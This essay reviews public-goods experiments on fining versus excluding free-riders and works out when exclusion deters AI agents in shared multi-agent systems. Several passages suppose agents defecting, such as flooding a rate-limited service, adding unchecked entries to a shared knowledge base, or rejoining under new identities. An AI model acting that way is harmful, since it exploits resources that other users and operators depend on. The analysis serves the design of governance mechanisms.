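# Excluding AI Agents That Defect Instead of Fining Them: What Public-Goods Experiments Predict

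## The public-goods game, fines and exclusion

A public-goods game is a laboratory exercise in which each member of a group splits an endowment between a private account and a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who put nothing in. Economists have run the game hundreds of times to study free-riding, which means contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others provide. They have also used it to compare ways of reducing free-riding, such as fining free-riders or excluding them from later rounds. Human groups that could vote members out often kept contributions high. People who run systems of interacting AI agents now face the same choice between fines and exclusion, but an AI agent may own nothing that a fine could take, while other agents and services can still refuse to deal with it.

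### The payoffs

In the linear version of the game each of n players starts a round with an endowment e. Player i contributes an amount cᵢ and keeps the rest. Every unit in the pot pays m units back to each member, so that

payoff of player i = e − cᵢ + m × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

There is a dilemma when the marginal return, m, is below 1 and n times m is above 1. A player who contributes a unit then gets back only m, which is less than the unit, while the members together get back n times m, which is more.

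Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used four players, an endowment of 20 tokens and a marginal return of 0.4. Suppose all four contribute everything. The pot holds 80 tokens and each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32, which beats the 20 that each would have had by keeping the endowment. Now let one player hold back. The pot holds 60 and pays 24 to everyone, so the free-rider finishes with 20 + 24 = 44 and the three contributors with 24 each. A single player's earnings look like this:

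| | Player contributes 20 | Player contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Other three contribute 20 each | 32 | 44 |
| Other three contribute nothing | 8 | 20 |

Contributing nothing earns a player 12 tokens more in both rows. The difference is the same whatever the others do, because each contributed token costs its owner 0.6 net and the others' tokens add the same amount to both columns. Each player therefore does best by contributing nothing, and four players who all reason this way end up with 20 tokens each when they could have had 32. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

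In theory, repeating the game does not make players contribute. If all the players know that it ends after ten rounds and that all of them care only about their own earnings, nobody contributes in round ten. Nothing that happens in round nine can then change round ten, so nobody contributes in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### What people do without sanctions

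People do not play like that, at least at first. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West pooled 237 games with 17,940 participants. The average first contribution was 49% of the endowment, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve earlier experiments in which 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing in the final round. The decline can be much faster than average. In *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman ran groups of sixteen with a marginal return of 0.2 and no sanctions. Contributions fell from 67% in the first round to 31% in the third and 8% in the fifteenth.

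One very large experiment, however, suggests that a group without sanctions need not collapse. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied fourteen features of the game at once, from group size to the wording of the choice, with 7,100 participants. In the first wave of games, players who could not fine one another still contributed 73% of their endowments on average. Some of those games let players chat, and some started with the money in the pot so that players had to withdraw it, which may explain part of the gap between this result and those of other experiments.

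Researchers still disagree about why contributions decay, and the answer affects what exclusion can do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, classed 55% of their participants as conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, and 23% as free-riders, who never contribute. They attribute the decline to many conditional cooperators wanting to give somewhat less than others give. This lowers contributions in each round, and in the next round these participants give slightly less than that lower level.

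Burton-Chellew and West think that most players don't understand the game at the start and learn from their own payoffs that contributing loses money. Consistent with this, contributions fell faster in games where a player's own choice accounted for more of that player's earnings, which makes the lesson easier to learn. Burton-Chellew and West also had people put money into a "black box" without knowing that other players were involved. In groups of three with a marginal return of 0.4, contributions dropped from 46% to 15% over sixteen rounds. Fairness can't explain that drop, so learning alone can produce the usual decline, but this doesn't prove that fairness plays no part when players know about one another.

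If Fischbacher and Gächter are right, removing free-riders eliminates one reason the others reduce their contributions, but contributions will still fall in a group where everyone wants to give a little less than average. If confusion is the main cause, removing a free-rider has little effect on the others, and exclusion has to work as a threat that makes low contributions unprofitable. Confusion would also make the slow decline in human contributions a poor guide to AI agents, because a program that can work out the best reply from the written rules doesn't need ten rounds to discover it.

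### What a fine takes and what exclusion takes

A fine is a deduction from a member's earnings. In most experiments, another member pays a fee to impose it. In Fehr and Gächter's game, players see what each of the others contributed and may then buy punishment points against them. Each point removes a tenth of what the target earned in that round. One point costs the buyer 1 token, three points cost 4 and ten cost 30.

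If each of the three contributors buys one point against the free-rider with 44 tokens, the free-rider loses 13.2 tokens and finishes with 30.8, slightly less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. The contributors spend 3 tokens in total, and nobody receives the 13.2. These fines therefore destroy money, whereas a court fine transfers it, usually to the state, and damages transfer it to the victim.

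Every contributor gains if the free-rider starts to contribute, but each would prefer that somebody else paid the fee for the fine. Leaving others to bear the cost of sanctioning is called second-order free-riding. If players were purely self-interested, nobody would ever buy a point.

In practice, people pay to fine others. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, Fehr and Gächter found that players contributed an average of 18.2 of their 20 tokens in the last round with fines and 3.2 without. It is less certain that fines make the group richer. Alsobay and colleagues compared games with fines to otherwise identical games without them. Fines raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment, but after subtracting the fines and the fees for imposing them, the effect on the group's earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on the set-up. Whether players could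 communicate predicted this effect far better than any other factor, and the ratio between what a fine cost and what it took away had almost no predictive value.

Exclusion means removing a member from later rounds or refusing to deal with them. An excluded member keeps past earnings, so the free-rider who made 44 tokens keeps all 44. Their loss is the income they would have received from the pot in later rounds, minus whatever they can still earn elsewhere (the outside option).

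In the expulsion experiment of Cinyabuguma and colleagues, expulsion could cost both the expelled player and the members who stayed. When at least half of the current members voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group, where the endowment was 5 experimental dollars a round instead of 10 and the only partners were other expelled players. With thirteen members left in the main group and all of them contributing, each could earn 26 a round, against about 5 for an expelled player. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 0.25. The remaining members also lost their share of the return on whatever the expelled player would have contributed. That loss was zero for a complete free-rider, but for someone who had been giving 5 a round it was 1 a round for each remaining member, much more than the voting fee.

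Exclusion punishes a player by taking away income from later rounds, so it has less effect as the game nears its end and none after the last round. Cinyabuguma and colleagues held no vote in their final round, and contributions collapsed in that round. A fine can still reduce earnings from the round just played, which is how Fehr and Gächter's groups could stay near full contribution in a round everyone knew was the last.

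Fines work even when players have almost no chance of facing the same partners in the next round. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which they reshuffled the groups every round, and the average contribution in the last round was 12.3 tokens with fines and 1.9 without. Expulsion would not have deterred anyone in these sessions, because each group was about to dissolve anyway.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

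*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent broadly, as any AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out without waiting for a person to approve each one. A language-model agent chooses its actions with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text.

Such an agent plays a public-goods game through a controlling program. The program sends the model the rules and the history so far, receives a contribution with the model's reasons, works out the payoffs, and prompts the model for the next round. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran groups of seven agents for fifteen rounds in this way. Each agent had a record of its own last five rounds and anonymised data on the others, and could spend 1 token to take 3 from another agent.

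The researchers deliberately left out any statement of what an agent should aim for. By contrast, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a game with four players and the same endowment and marginal return as Fehr and Gächter's, and its prompt gives each agent the sole objective of maximising its own score. This difference may matter because the students in Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiment took home real money, whereas a language-model agent's tokens are only numbers in a text. How hard the model works to increase them may depend on whether the prompt includes that objective.

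Outside the laboratory, an AI agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it, gains or loses by what it does. When an agent causes harm, the law currently seeks to hold the operator responsible. AI agents cannot own property, make contracts in their own right or be held liable, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*. In the United States, the people and entities behind an agent are generally accountable for it, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). An agent itself therefore cannot be made to pay a fine.

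Fining an agent's operator requires identifying the operator first. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system without establishing who is legally responsible for it.

Even when the operator is known, penalizing the operator may not change what the agent does. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that agents make countless decisions that no human reviews, so law will sometimes have to act on the agents directly. They reason that a competent agent will avoid harmful conduct if the sanction, on balance, sets back the agent's own goal. This does not require the agent to have feelings or money. An agent without money still has a task and usually needs other agents, data or services to finish it, so denying it access to them sets the task back.

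Several proposals already rely on this kind of refusal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes soft from hard exclusion. Under soft exclusion, an agent keeps running but may deal only with a limited set of counterparties or in a probationary pool. Hard exclusion removes the agent for a set time or number of interactions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that organisations with a reputation to protect may encourage their peers to ostracise agents that have caused harm.

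The premise that an AI agent has nothing to lose but its dealings with others may be wrong. Some agents already control electronic wallets, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* describes how these can move money even though the agents have no legal standing. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, run by AI systems and owned by humans, that could hold property and be sued. Fines might also be collected from deposits or from operators held liable for their agents. The later section on fines that can reach an AI agent tests the premise against these possibilities.

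### Defection outside the laboratory

In the game, a defector can be identified by its low contribution, but deployed agents seldom produce a number like that. For example, several agents might share a service that accepts only a limited number of requests per minute. An agent that sends every request five times gets served sooner, as long as the others hold back. If they all do it, the service clogs and nobody gains. Holding back is the contribution here, and an agent that floods the service is a free-rider. Fehr and Gächter treat a queue as a public good for the same reason, since everyone benefits from the order but has an incentive to push ahead.

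Contribution is harder to define in a shared knowledge base, where agents use entries that other agents have written and checked. An agent could defect by reading everything and checking nothing, but one that adds many unchecked entries may do more damage. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which sets out rules for such a knowledge base, notes that contributing takes an agent very little effort, while review is a resource that a faulty agent can waste. An agent that added many unchecked entries would look generous to anyone who only counted them. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as contributing before applying an exclusion rule. The experimenters settled this in advance by giving everyone tokens.

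*Deliberative Curation* sanctions agents by limiting how fast they may act and suspending their privileges. Some of the agents are stateless, meaning they carry no memory from one session to the next, and the protocol does not rely on deterring them. For those agents, the sanctions serve as containment, slowing or stopping the damage whether or not the agents respond. The human experiments combine containment with deterrence, since a vote both removed a low contributor and warned everyone who remained. When agents cannot remember a warning and their operators do not respond to one, exclusion works only by removing the agent.

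## What human groups did when they could vote free-riders out

Cinyabuguma and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment in which players of a public-goods game could expel one another. They recruited 128 Brown University undergraduates and ran eight sessions of sixteen people. In four sessions, participants played a fifteen-round game without expulsion, then another with it. In the other four, they could expel one another in both games. Players heard about the second game only after the first was over, so expecting it could not affect how they played the first.

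After every round of an expulsion game except the last, players saw what each of the others had contributed in that round and the two before it, along with everyone's average contribution and earnings. Players were identified by letters instead of names, and kept the same letter throughout. They could vote against as many people as they liked, and then saw how many votes each person had received. In a full group, anyone who received eight votes moved permanently to the poorer second group. A vote cost 0.25, about one US cent, if it succeeded and nothing if it fell short.

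### Contributions rose before the first vote

In the sessions that began with the game without expulsion, contributions fell to 8% of the endowment by the end of that game. When the same people started the expulsion game, they contributed 83% in the first round, before any vote. The restart may partly explain that jump, since contributions often recover when a game begins again. But 83% is also well above the 67% they contributed in the first round of the earlier game, and sessions that began with the expulsion game opened at 87%.

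When groups could expel members, contributions rose instead of decaying. In the sessions that had begun without expulsion, contributions reached nearly 98% of the endowment by round twelve. In the sessions that played the expulsion game twice, they stayed between 90% and 94% for most of the first game. In the second game, every remaining member of every group contributed the full endowment from round ten to round thirteen.

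These figures leave out the expelled players, most of whom soon contributed nothing. Even with them included, average contributions in each of the twelve expulsion games were higher than in any of the four games without expulsion. The researchers could compare 52 of the players who were not expelled across both kinds of game. Of these, 51 gave more when expulsion was possible, and the other one gave everything in both.

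### Few expulsions and many warnings

Groups that had just played without expulsion removed an average of 4.5 of their sixteen members. Groups that started with the expulsion game removed an average of 2.25 the first time they played it and 1.25 the second. According to Cinyabuguma and colleagues' round-by-round figures, the groups with the most expulsions removed an average of two members after the first round and almost nobody over the next eleven. They removed two more after rounds thirteen and fourteen, when some players had begun to contribute less as the end approached. One group removed nobody in its second expulsion game and still contributed at high levels.

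Every expelled player was the lowest or second-lowest contributor at the time, but in 17 of the 32 expulsions the player had put something into the pot that round, about 6 of the 10 dollars on average. Players judged one another against the group's average, so the standard rose as contributions did. Someone who gave 8 dollars was more likely to receive votes for expulsion when the average was 9.5 than when it was 8.

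A group that judges this way can expel a member who contributes a lot, and it then loses that member's future contributions. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimated that the average expelled player would have contributed about $14 over the rest of the game. That would have been worth $2.83 to each remaining member, about eleven times the fee for voting.

Players who received some votes, but too few to expel them, usually contributed more in the next round. Each vote was associated with a contribution about 0.4 dollars higher, or about 2 dollars higher for five votes, out of a maximum of 10. However, Cinyabuguma and colleagues based this estimate only on people who stayed in the main group to the end. It leaves out anyone who ignored the warnings and was expelled, so it probably overstates how well warnings worked.

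Seeing someone else expelled mainly affected players who had received votes themselves. A few of the highest contributors, who had received no votes, gave slightly less after the first vote because they could see that people who gave less had not been expelled. They usually raised their contributions again as the rest of the group moved towards full contribution.

### Earnings, and the collapse in the last round

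A member of the main group usually earned about five times as much per round as an expelled player. Still, average earnings across all sixteen players, including those expelled, were higher in each of the twelve games with expulsion than in any of the four games without it.

An example shows how this is possible. Suppose three players have been expelled and the other thirteen contribute everything. The thirteen earn 26 each and the three earn 5 each, an average of about 22 across all sixteen. If all sixteen stayed and each contributed a fifth of their endowment, slightly more than players gave in the second half of the game without expulsion, they would earn only 14.4 each. But if all sixteen contributed everything, they would earn 32 each, so a group that expels three members still misses more than half of the gain over 14.4 that full cooperation would bring.

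Contributions collapsed in the last round, after the final vote, which economists call an end-game effect. This happened even in groups where everyone had contributed everything two rounds earlier. In all four sessions where participants played the expulsion game twice, the drop was larger the second time.

Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that fear of expulsion was the main reason for the high contributions. They also argue that relying on a threat kept players from learning to trust one another. They point to experiments in which players could talk, or in which high contributors ended up grouped together, where contributions were comparable before the last round but fell much less in it.

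The collapse is good evidence for the argument about fear, but the argument about trust is more speculative, since those other experiments differed in more than the absence of a threat and nobody measured trust. After the collapse, the same people returned to high contributions as soon as the second expulsion game began and they could vote again.

### Smaller groups, where each exclusion costs more

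A group of sixteen can lose a few members more easily than a group of six, where each exclusion removes a sixth of the largest possible pot. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) tested groups of six in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*. Their 96 participants, students at the University of Bonn, played ten rounds with exclusion and ten without, and half of them played the rounds with exclusion first. The marginal return was 0.6. Each player had one free vote per round, and three votes permanently removed a member of a full group. Players saw only the current round's contributions, so they could not base their votes on someone's longer record. Excluded players still received their endowment of 10 tokens a round but took no further part.

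In this game, six full contributors earn 36 tokens each, for a group total of 216. After one player is excluded, the remaining five can earn at most 30 each and the excluded player gets 10, so the total falls to 160. If the excluded player was a complete free-rider, though, the others lose only the chance that the player would have started contributing, because five full contributors earn 30 each in that round with or without the free-rider.

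Groups in Bonn excluded members more readily than groups at Brown. In the first round, 70% of participants cast a vote. Groups excluded nine people in that round and seven more in the second. By the end, they had excluded 33 of the 96 participants, about a third. At Brown the share ranged from 8% to 28%. Free voting in Bonn may explain part of the difference.

In Bonn, the members who remained in the group contributed more than 80% of their endowments after the first few rounds. Across all six original members, counting those excluded as giving nothing, the average was around 70%. Both figures were higher than in the game without exclusion, where contributions declined sharply, as they usually do.

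Maier-Rigaud and colleagues then compared group averages over all ten rounds. For members who were not excluded, the improvement was significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred times. When excluded members were also counted, it was significant only at the 7% level, which does not meet the 5% threshold economists usually use. In the preprint's abstract, they still called the net effect on earnings "positive and significant".

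Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010) were more careful in the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title. They described the net effect on earnings only as "positive" and added that exclusion raised contributions significantly except in the first and last periods. So the players in Bonn, unlike those at Brown, did not clearly contribute more before anyone had been excluded. The Bonn results are good evidence that exclusion raises contributions among those who remain in a small group, but weaker evidence that the original members end up better off on average.

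### Groups that chose whether to have exclusion

In both of these experiments, the researchers decided that players could exclude one another. *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2019) instead let each group decide by majority vote whether to allow exclusion. Students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of five with a marginal return of 0.4, in four phases of five rounds each, and voted on the rule at the start of each phase. If the group allowed exclusion, three votes removed a member of a full group until the next phase began. The excluded player still received the endowment.

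For 23 of the groups, the exclusion rule was free. For another 23, choosing it cut everyone's endowment from 10 tokens to 8 for the whole phase, whether or not the group went on to exclude anybody. In both cases, most people voted against it at first, and support grew with experience:

| | First phase | Fourth phase |
|---|---|---|
| Free rule: players voting for it | 37% | 80% |
| Free rule: groups playing with it | 7 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
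| Costly rule: players voting for it | 16% | 49% |
| Costly rule: groups playing with it | 1 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

Players who earned little in a phase without exclusion were more likely to vote for it in the next. Few changed their minds after that, and no group that started with exclusion voted to drop it.

Contributions averaged 76% of the endowment under the free rule and 74% under the costly rule, compared with 41% without exclusion in both cases. Counting those who were excluded, players earned 15.7 tokens a round under the free rule and 14.1 without exclusion, but only 12.4 under the costly rule.

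The fee canceled the gain from higher contributions. Even if nobody is excluded, five members who each contribute 74% of an 8-token endowment earn about 13.9 tokens, slightly less than players earned without any rule. The rest of the fall in earnings came from excluding members, which left fewer people to pay into the pot and share in it. Still, about half the groups had adopted the costly rule by the end. Dannenberg and colleagues think that many cooperators cared about a fairer outcome as well as their own earnings. That motive also matters for who will pay to exclude others.

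When groups first played with the free exclusion rule, those who had voted for it contributed 83% in the opening round, while those who had voted against it contributed 59%. Supporters and opponents contributed about the same in the game without exclusion, which suggests that many supporters were willing to contribute once they had some protection against free-riders. Opponents largely caught up after some experience with the rule.

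Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that, at Brown, members who contributed less voted more often than generous members to expel low contributors. They suggest that reluctant contributors, once forced to contribute, resented anyone who did not. The pattern was weaker among people who were never expelled, so some of it comes from free-riders who voted against other free-riders and were then expelled themselves.

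Groups that adopt exclusion might be more cooperative to begin with, so Dannenberg and colleagues matched each group that chose its own rules with another that had to play the same sequence of games. When exclusion was imposed, contributions averaged 73% if excluding was free and 71% if it was costly, and neither figure was significantly lower than when groups chose the rule. Most of the effect came from the rule itself, though 23 groups of each kind may have been too few to detect a modest benefit from choosing it.

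Removing low contributors explained only part of the improvement. Dannenberg and colleagues compared the players who were never excluded with the top contributors in the game without exclusion, leaving out each group's lowest contributors. The players under the exclusion rule still gave more.

Some groups excluded so many people that cooperating no longer brought any gain. Under the free rule, 12% of groups had only two members left by the end of a phase. With a marginal return of 0.4, each token put in the pot returned 0.4 to each member, or 0.8 in total, so contributing made the pair poorer.

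Contributions dropped at the end of every phase, when exclusion was no longer possible, to about the level of the game without exclusion. Masclet (2003), in *Ostracism in Work Teams*, found a similar drop within single rounds. Each round had two contribution stages with a vote between them, and a single vote could exclude a player from the second stage. Contributions rose in the stage before the vote and fell back to about the level of an ordinary game in the stage after it.

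### How fines compare

Fines can raise contributions just as high, and Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups kept theirs up even in the last round. But exclusion had a better effect on earnings and was better targeted.

Maier-Rigaud and colleagues reviewed earlier work on fines and concluded that fines do not increase earnings once the cost of punishing is subtracted. Dannenberg and colleagues add that clear gains often appear late in a game or in games with many rounds. Groups probably pay for many of their fines early, while free-riders are still learning how little they can contribute without being fined, and benefit later. A ten-round experiment may therefore understate the benefit of fines. Mistakenly excluding a member does more harm when more rounds are left, because the group loses that member's contribution in every one of them.

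Many fines also fell on a group's highest contributors. Cinyabuguma and colleagues calculated the share as between a fifth and a third of all fines, using data from Fehr and Gächter's experiment and two others. Fining or excluding a high contributor is called a perverse sanction, and the motive is often revenge. A free-rider who has just been fined is still in the group, has money to spend on fines, and can guess that the high contributors were responsible. That player can retaliate without anyone else's agreement.

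In the experiment at Brown, about 18% of expulsion votes went against players who had contributed more than the average. No high contributor was ever expelled, because expulsion required votes from at least half of the group and too few players voted to expel high contributors.

How well a majority rule protects high contributors depends on the size of the group. If each of the other fifteen members independently has a one-in-five chance of voting against a particular high contributor, the chance of reaching the eight votes needed for exclusion is about 0.4%. In a group of six, where three of five votes are enough, the same one-in-five chance leads to exclusion about 6% of the time. The risk can be much higher in a group of any size if the bad votes are not independent, because several members share a grudge or make the same mistake.

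The smaller experiments fit this reasoning. In Magdeburg, groups that chose the exclusion rule excluded only their lowest contributors, and Dannenberg and colleagues report one exception among groups that had the rule imposed on them. In Masclet's experiment, where one vote was enough to exclude someone, some people who had contributed more than average were excluded. The same happened in an experiment by Charness and Yang (2014), which used majority votes in groups that began with three members.

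Exclusion also limits revenge. Expelled players can no longer vote in the group. Players who survive a vote can see how many people voted to expel them but not who, so they can retaliate against the group but can't target those voters.

Much of exclusion's accuracy in targeting free-riders may come from majority rule rather than from exclusion itself. In these experiments, individuals decided on fines while majorities usually decided on exclusions, so comparing the two sanctions also means comparing two ways of deciding. Cinyabuguma and colleagues mention an experiment by Ertan, Page and Putterman in which groups voted on which levels of contribution members were allowed to fine. In 160 votes, no group permitted fines on people who gave more than the average.

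### What the successful groups had in common

In all of these experiments, members had exact, correct information about what each person had contributed. (Feinberg and colleagues found in 2014 that cooperators also excluded low contributors when their only information was a note from a previous group.) Membership was worth keeping as long as the others contributed. The experimenters also controlled who could enter the group, so an excluded player could not return under a different identifying letter.

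Groups also voted often, which kept the threat of expulsion near. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, Lowen and Schmitt (2013) allowed only one expulsion vote, after round five of fifteen. In one version they added a vote after round ten on whether to punish the remaining players, and contributions rose in the rounds before it. Like the drops in contributions at the end of a game or phase, this rise suggests that players respond more to an upcoming vote than to the memory of an earlier one.

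The effect held across experiments that differed in other ways. Groups started with three to sixteen members, and the marginal return was 0.2 at Brown, 0.4 in Magdeburg and 0.6 in Bonn. Exclusion lasted for the rest of the game in some experiments and for part of a single round in Masclet's. Voting was free in some experiments and carried a fee in others.

The size of the effect varied. Dannenberg and colleagues report average contributions under exclusion of about 90% at Brown and 80% in Bonn, compared with 71% to 73% in their own groups with an imposed rule. They suggest contributions were higher in the earlier experiments because exclusion had harsher consequences there. The short phases in their own experiment probably also lowered contributions, since one round in every five had no vote after it, compared with one in fifteen at Brown.

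Cinyabuguma and colleagues warn against generalising. They attribute the rise in earnings partly to how drastic expulsion was, which they say depended on "a specific configuration of parameters". For example, players expelled to the second group at Brown had an endowment of 5 and a marginal return of 0.2, so they could gain from contributing only if at least six of them did so, and no second group ever had six members. If ten people had ended up there and all contributed, each would have earned 10 a round, as much as a member of a main group in which nobody contributed, and expulsion would have been a much weaker threat.

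## How large the loss from exclusion must be

Exclusion deters an agent only if the loss from being shut out outweighs the gain from defecting. How large that loss must be depends on how likely exclusion is, and the public-goods game is simple enough that we can calculate it exactly.

By contributing nothing for one round, an agent gains (1 − m) × e, where m is the marginal return and e the endowment. Let q be the chance that defecting leads to exclusion, and assume for now that the group never excludes a contributor. An agent that cares only about its own earnings then does better by contributing when

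q × (value of staying − value of being out) > (1 − m) × e

Each value is what the agent can expect to earn from the next round on. If the group sometimes excludes contributors by mistake, q must be the amount by which defecting raises the chance of exclusion.

A fine of size L, charged with the same probability q as exclusion, deters defection when q × L exceeds the gain from defecting. Exclusion therefore works like a fine equal to the value the agent loses by being excluded. But rule-makers can set the size of a fine, while the loss from exclusion depends on how well the group is doing and what the agent can earn elsewhere.

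*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) applies the same condition to dismissal from a job. In its model, workers can save effort by shirking, and the employer sometimes catches those who do. Workers make the effort only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the difference in value between having the job and being unemployed, is at least as large as the effort saved. If a fired worker could start an equally good job at once, workers would lose nothing by being fired and everybody would shirk.

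### When nobody knows which round is the last

In a group of sixteen agents with the parameters of the Brown experiment, an endowment of 10 and a marginal return of 0.2, an agent gains 0.8 × 10 = 8 by defecting once. A member of a fully cooperating group earns 32 a round and an excluded agent earns 5, so an excluded agent loses 27 in every round that follows.

Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ. The expected number of further rounds is δ / (1 − δ), which is nine when δ is 0.9. A permanently excluded agent then loses an expected 9 × 27 = 243, so an 8 / 243 chance of exclusion, or about 3.3%, is enough to deter defection.

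| Continuation probability | Expected further rounds | Loss from permanent exclusion | Chance of exclusion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 2,673 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 243 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 27 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 9 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 6.75 | even certainty is too little |

The relevant continuation probability is the chance that this particular agent will deal with the group again. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, workers who are likely to leave soon have less reason not to shirk. An agent with only one task to complete has a continuation probability near zero, even if the group goes on for years.

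The 3.3% also assumes that the other members contribute everything. If they contribute half, a member earns 21 a round and the required chance of expulsion rises to 5.6%. If they contribute nothing, it rises to 18%, and expulsion is still a loss only because expelled players at Brown had a smaller endowment. In Bonn and Magdeburg, excluded players kept the whole endowment, so they lost nothing by being excluded from a group that had stopped contributing. The threat of exclusion is therefore a poor way to restart cooperation, because it is weakest in groups where cooperation has already failed.

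At Brown, a player who spent one round outside a fully cooperating group lost 3.4 times the gain from defecting. The ratio was 6.5 in Bonn and 1.7 in Magdeburg. Magdeburg also had the lowest contributions, which fits the condition. But Bonn had lower contributions than Brown despite its larger ratio, so the size of the loss can't fully explain the differences in contributions.

### When everybody knows the last round

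The calculation changes if the sixteen agents know that the game ends after round 15. None of them has a reason to contribute in that round, so a member earns 10 and an excluded agent earns 5. An agent excluded after round 14 therefore loses 5, which is less than the 8 it gains by defecting, so even certain exclusion would not deter defection in round 14. If nobody contributes in rounds 14 and 15, an agent excluded after round 13 loses 10, and the chance of exclusion must be at least 0.8 to deter defection in round 13.

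If the chance of exclusion is 0.8 or higher, cooperation holds in round 13, and the earlier rounds are much easier to protect. Exclusion after round 12 then means a loss of 27 + 10 = 37, so a 22% chance is enough to protect that round. If the chance is lower than 0.8, cooperation fails in round 13 too, and the same test applies to round 12 with a smaller loss at stake. With a 10% chance, cooperation fails from the first round, because fourteen rounds at a loss of 5 come to only 70, and a tenth of 70 is less than the 8 gained by defecting. A 10% chance therefore deters nobody here, although it is three times what the open-ended game needed at δ = 0.9.

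These figures assume that the group excludes nobody in round 14 for doing what everyone else does. The Brown groups fit that assumption because they judged members against the average. A rule with a fixed minimum contribution does worse. Suppose it excludes every non-contributor with certainty. An agent that contributes in round 13 stays for round 14, defects along with everyone else, and is excluded from round 15 anyway. It loses 8 by contributing and gains only 5 in return, because it earns 10 instead of 5 in round 14. The same comparison holds in every earlier round, so agents that reason this way never contribute.

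Requiring members to pay to exclude someone creates a further difficulty. Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that a player who cared only about money would never pay for an expulsion after round 14, since that player would earn 10 in the last round with or without it. Without a credible vote after round 14, there is no threat of expulsion in that round, and the same reasoning again removes the threat from every earlier round. A platform that excludes automatically avoids this problem, but the loss from exclusion is still small in the final rounds.

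The Brown students didn't reason back that far, and their contributions collapsed only in the last round. But they did respond to the shrinking loss. In the sessions where students played the expulsion game twice, the closer the game was to its end, the less each vote against a player raised that player's next contribution.

### When an excluded agent has somewhere else to go

An excluded agent may do much better than 5 a round. Suppose it can join an equally good group at once but loses F in doing so, perhaps through a registration fee or the work of building up a new record. Its loss from exclusion is then only F, however long the game goes on. To deter defection, F has to exceed 16 if the chance of exclusion is 50%, and 80 if the chance is 10%.

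A waiting time restores some of the loss. If the agent pays F straight away and then spends w rounds earning 5 before it can rejoin, it loses

F + 27 × (δ + δ² + … + δʷ)

With a continuation probability of 0.9, this gives:

| Wait before rejoining | Loss if re-entry is free | Chance needed | Loss if re-entry costs 10 | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no chance is enough | 10 | 80% |
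| 1 round | 24.3 | 33% | 34.3 | 23% |
| 3 rounds | 65.9 | 12% | 75.9 | 11% |
| 10 rounds | 158.3 | 5.1% | 168.3 | 4.8% |

An agent excluded for ten rounds loses about two-thirds of what it would lose if excluded permanently, because the game may well end before the later rounds. The re-entry cost matters most when the exclusion is short.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's model also suggests that exclusion can be a weaker threat when there are many groups. A single employer can give workers something to lose by paying more than the going wage. If every employer does so, a fired worker can look for another job at the same high wage, and in the model the threat of unemployment, meaning a long enough wait for that job, keeps workers from shirking. By the same logic, exclusion from a well-run group of agents is a strong threat while that group is the only one. If there are twenty such groups, all short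 of members and admitting newcomers immediately, an agent excluded from one of them loses almost nothing.

In that model, dismissal carries no stigma, because all workers are identical and the next employer learns nothing bad from it. Groups that shared their exclusion records could make an excluded agent wait much longer to join another group, provided they could recognise it under a new identity.

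### Defectors who would rather be out

In some settings, the defector wants to be excluded. A free-rider in a public-goods game wants to stay because it gets a share of the pot without contributing. An agent that finds the shared work more trouble than it is worth doesn't have that reason to stay, so exclusion only relieves it of the work.

*Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, by Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, studied this problem in a simulation for the 2023 COINE workshop on the governance of multi-agent systems. Ninety agents, all rule-based programs rather than language models, tried to climb out of a pit with sixty levels, each guarded by an enemy. In each fight an agent could attack, defend or cower. Cowering restored a little health and stamina and was the safe choice for the individual, but the group needed fighters to survive. Expelling an agent that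 cowered from the fighting would have been "indistinguishable from non-participation".

They instead excluded defectors from the weapons, shields and potions that the group shared out after each victory. An elected leader could deny a defector its share for a number of levels. When the length of exclusion was fixed, the group climbed highest if defectors lost their share for four levels. With no exclusion, defectors received weapons that they didn't use. With exclusions of seven levels or more, too few agents had the equipment to fight. Lengthening the exclusion by one level with each repeat offence avoided this shortage, because few agents offended often enough to be excluded for long.

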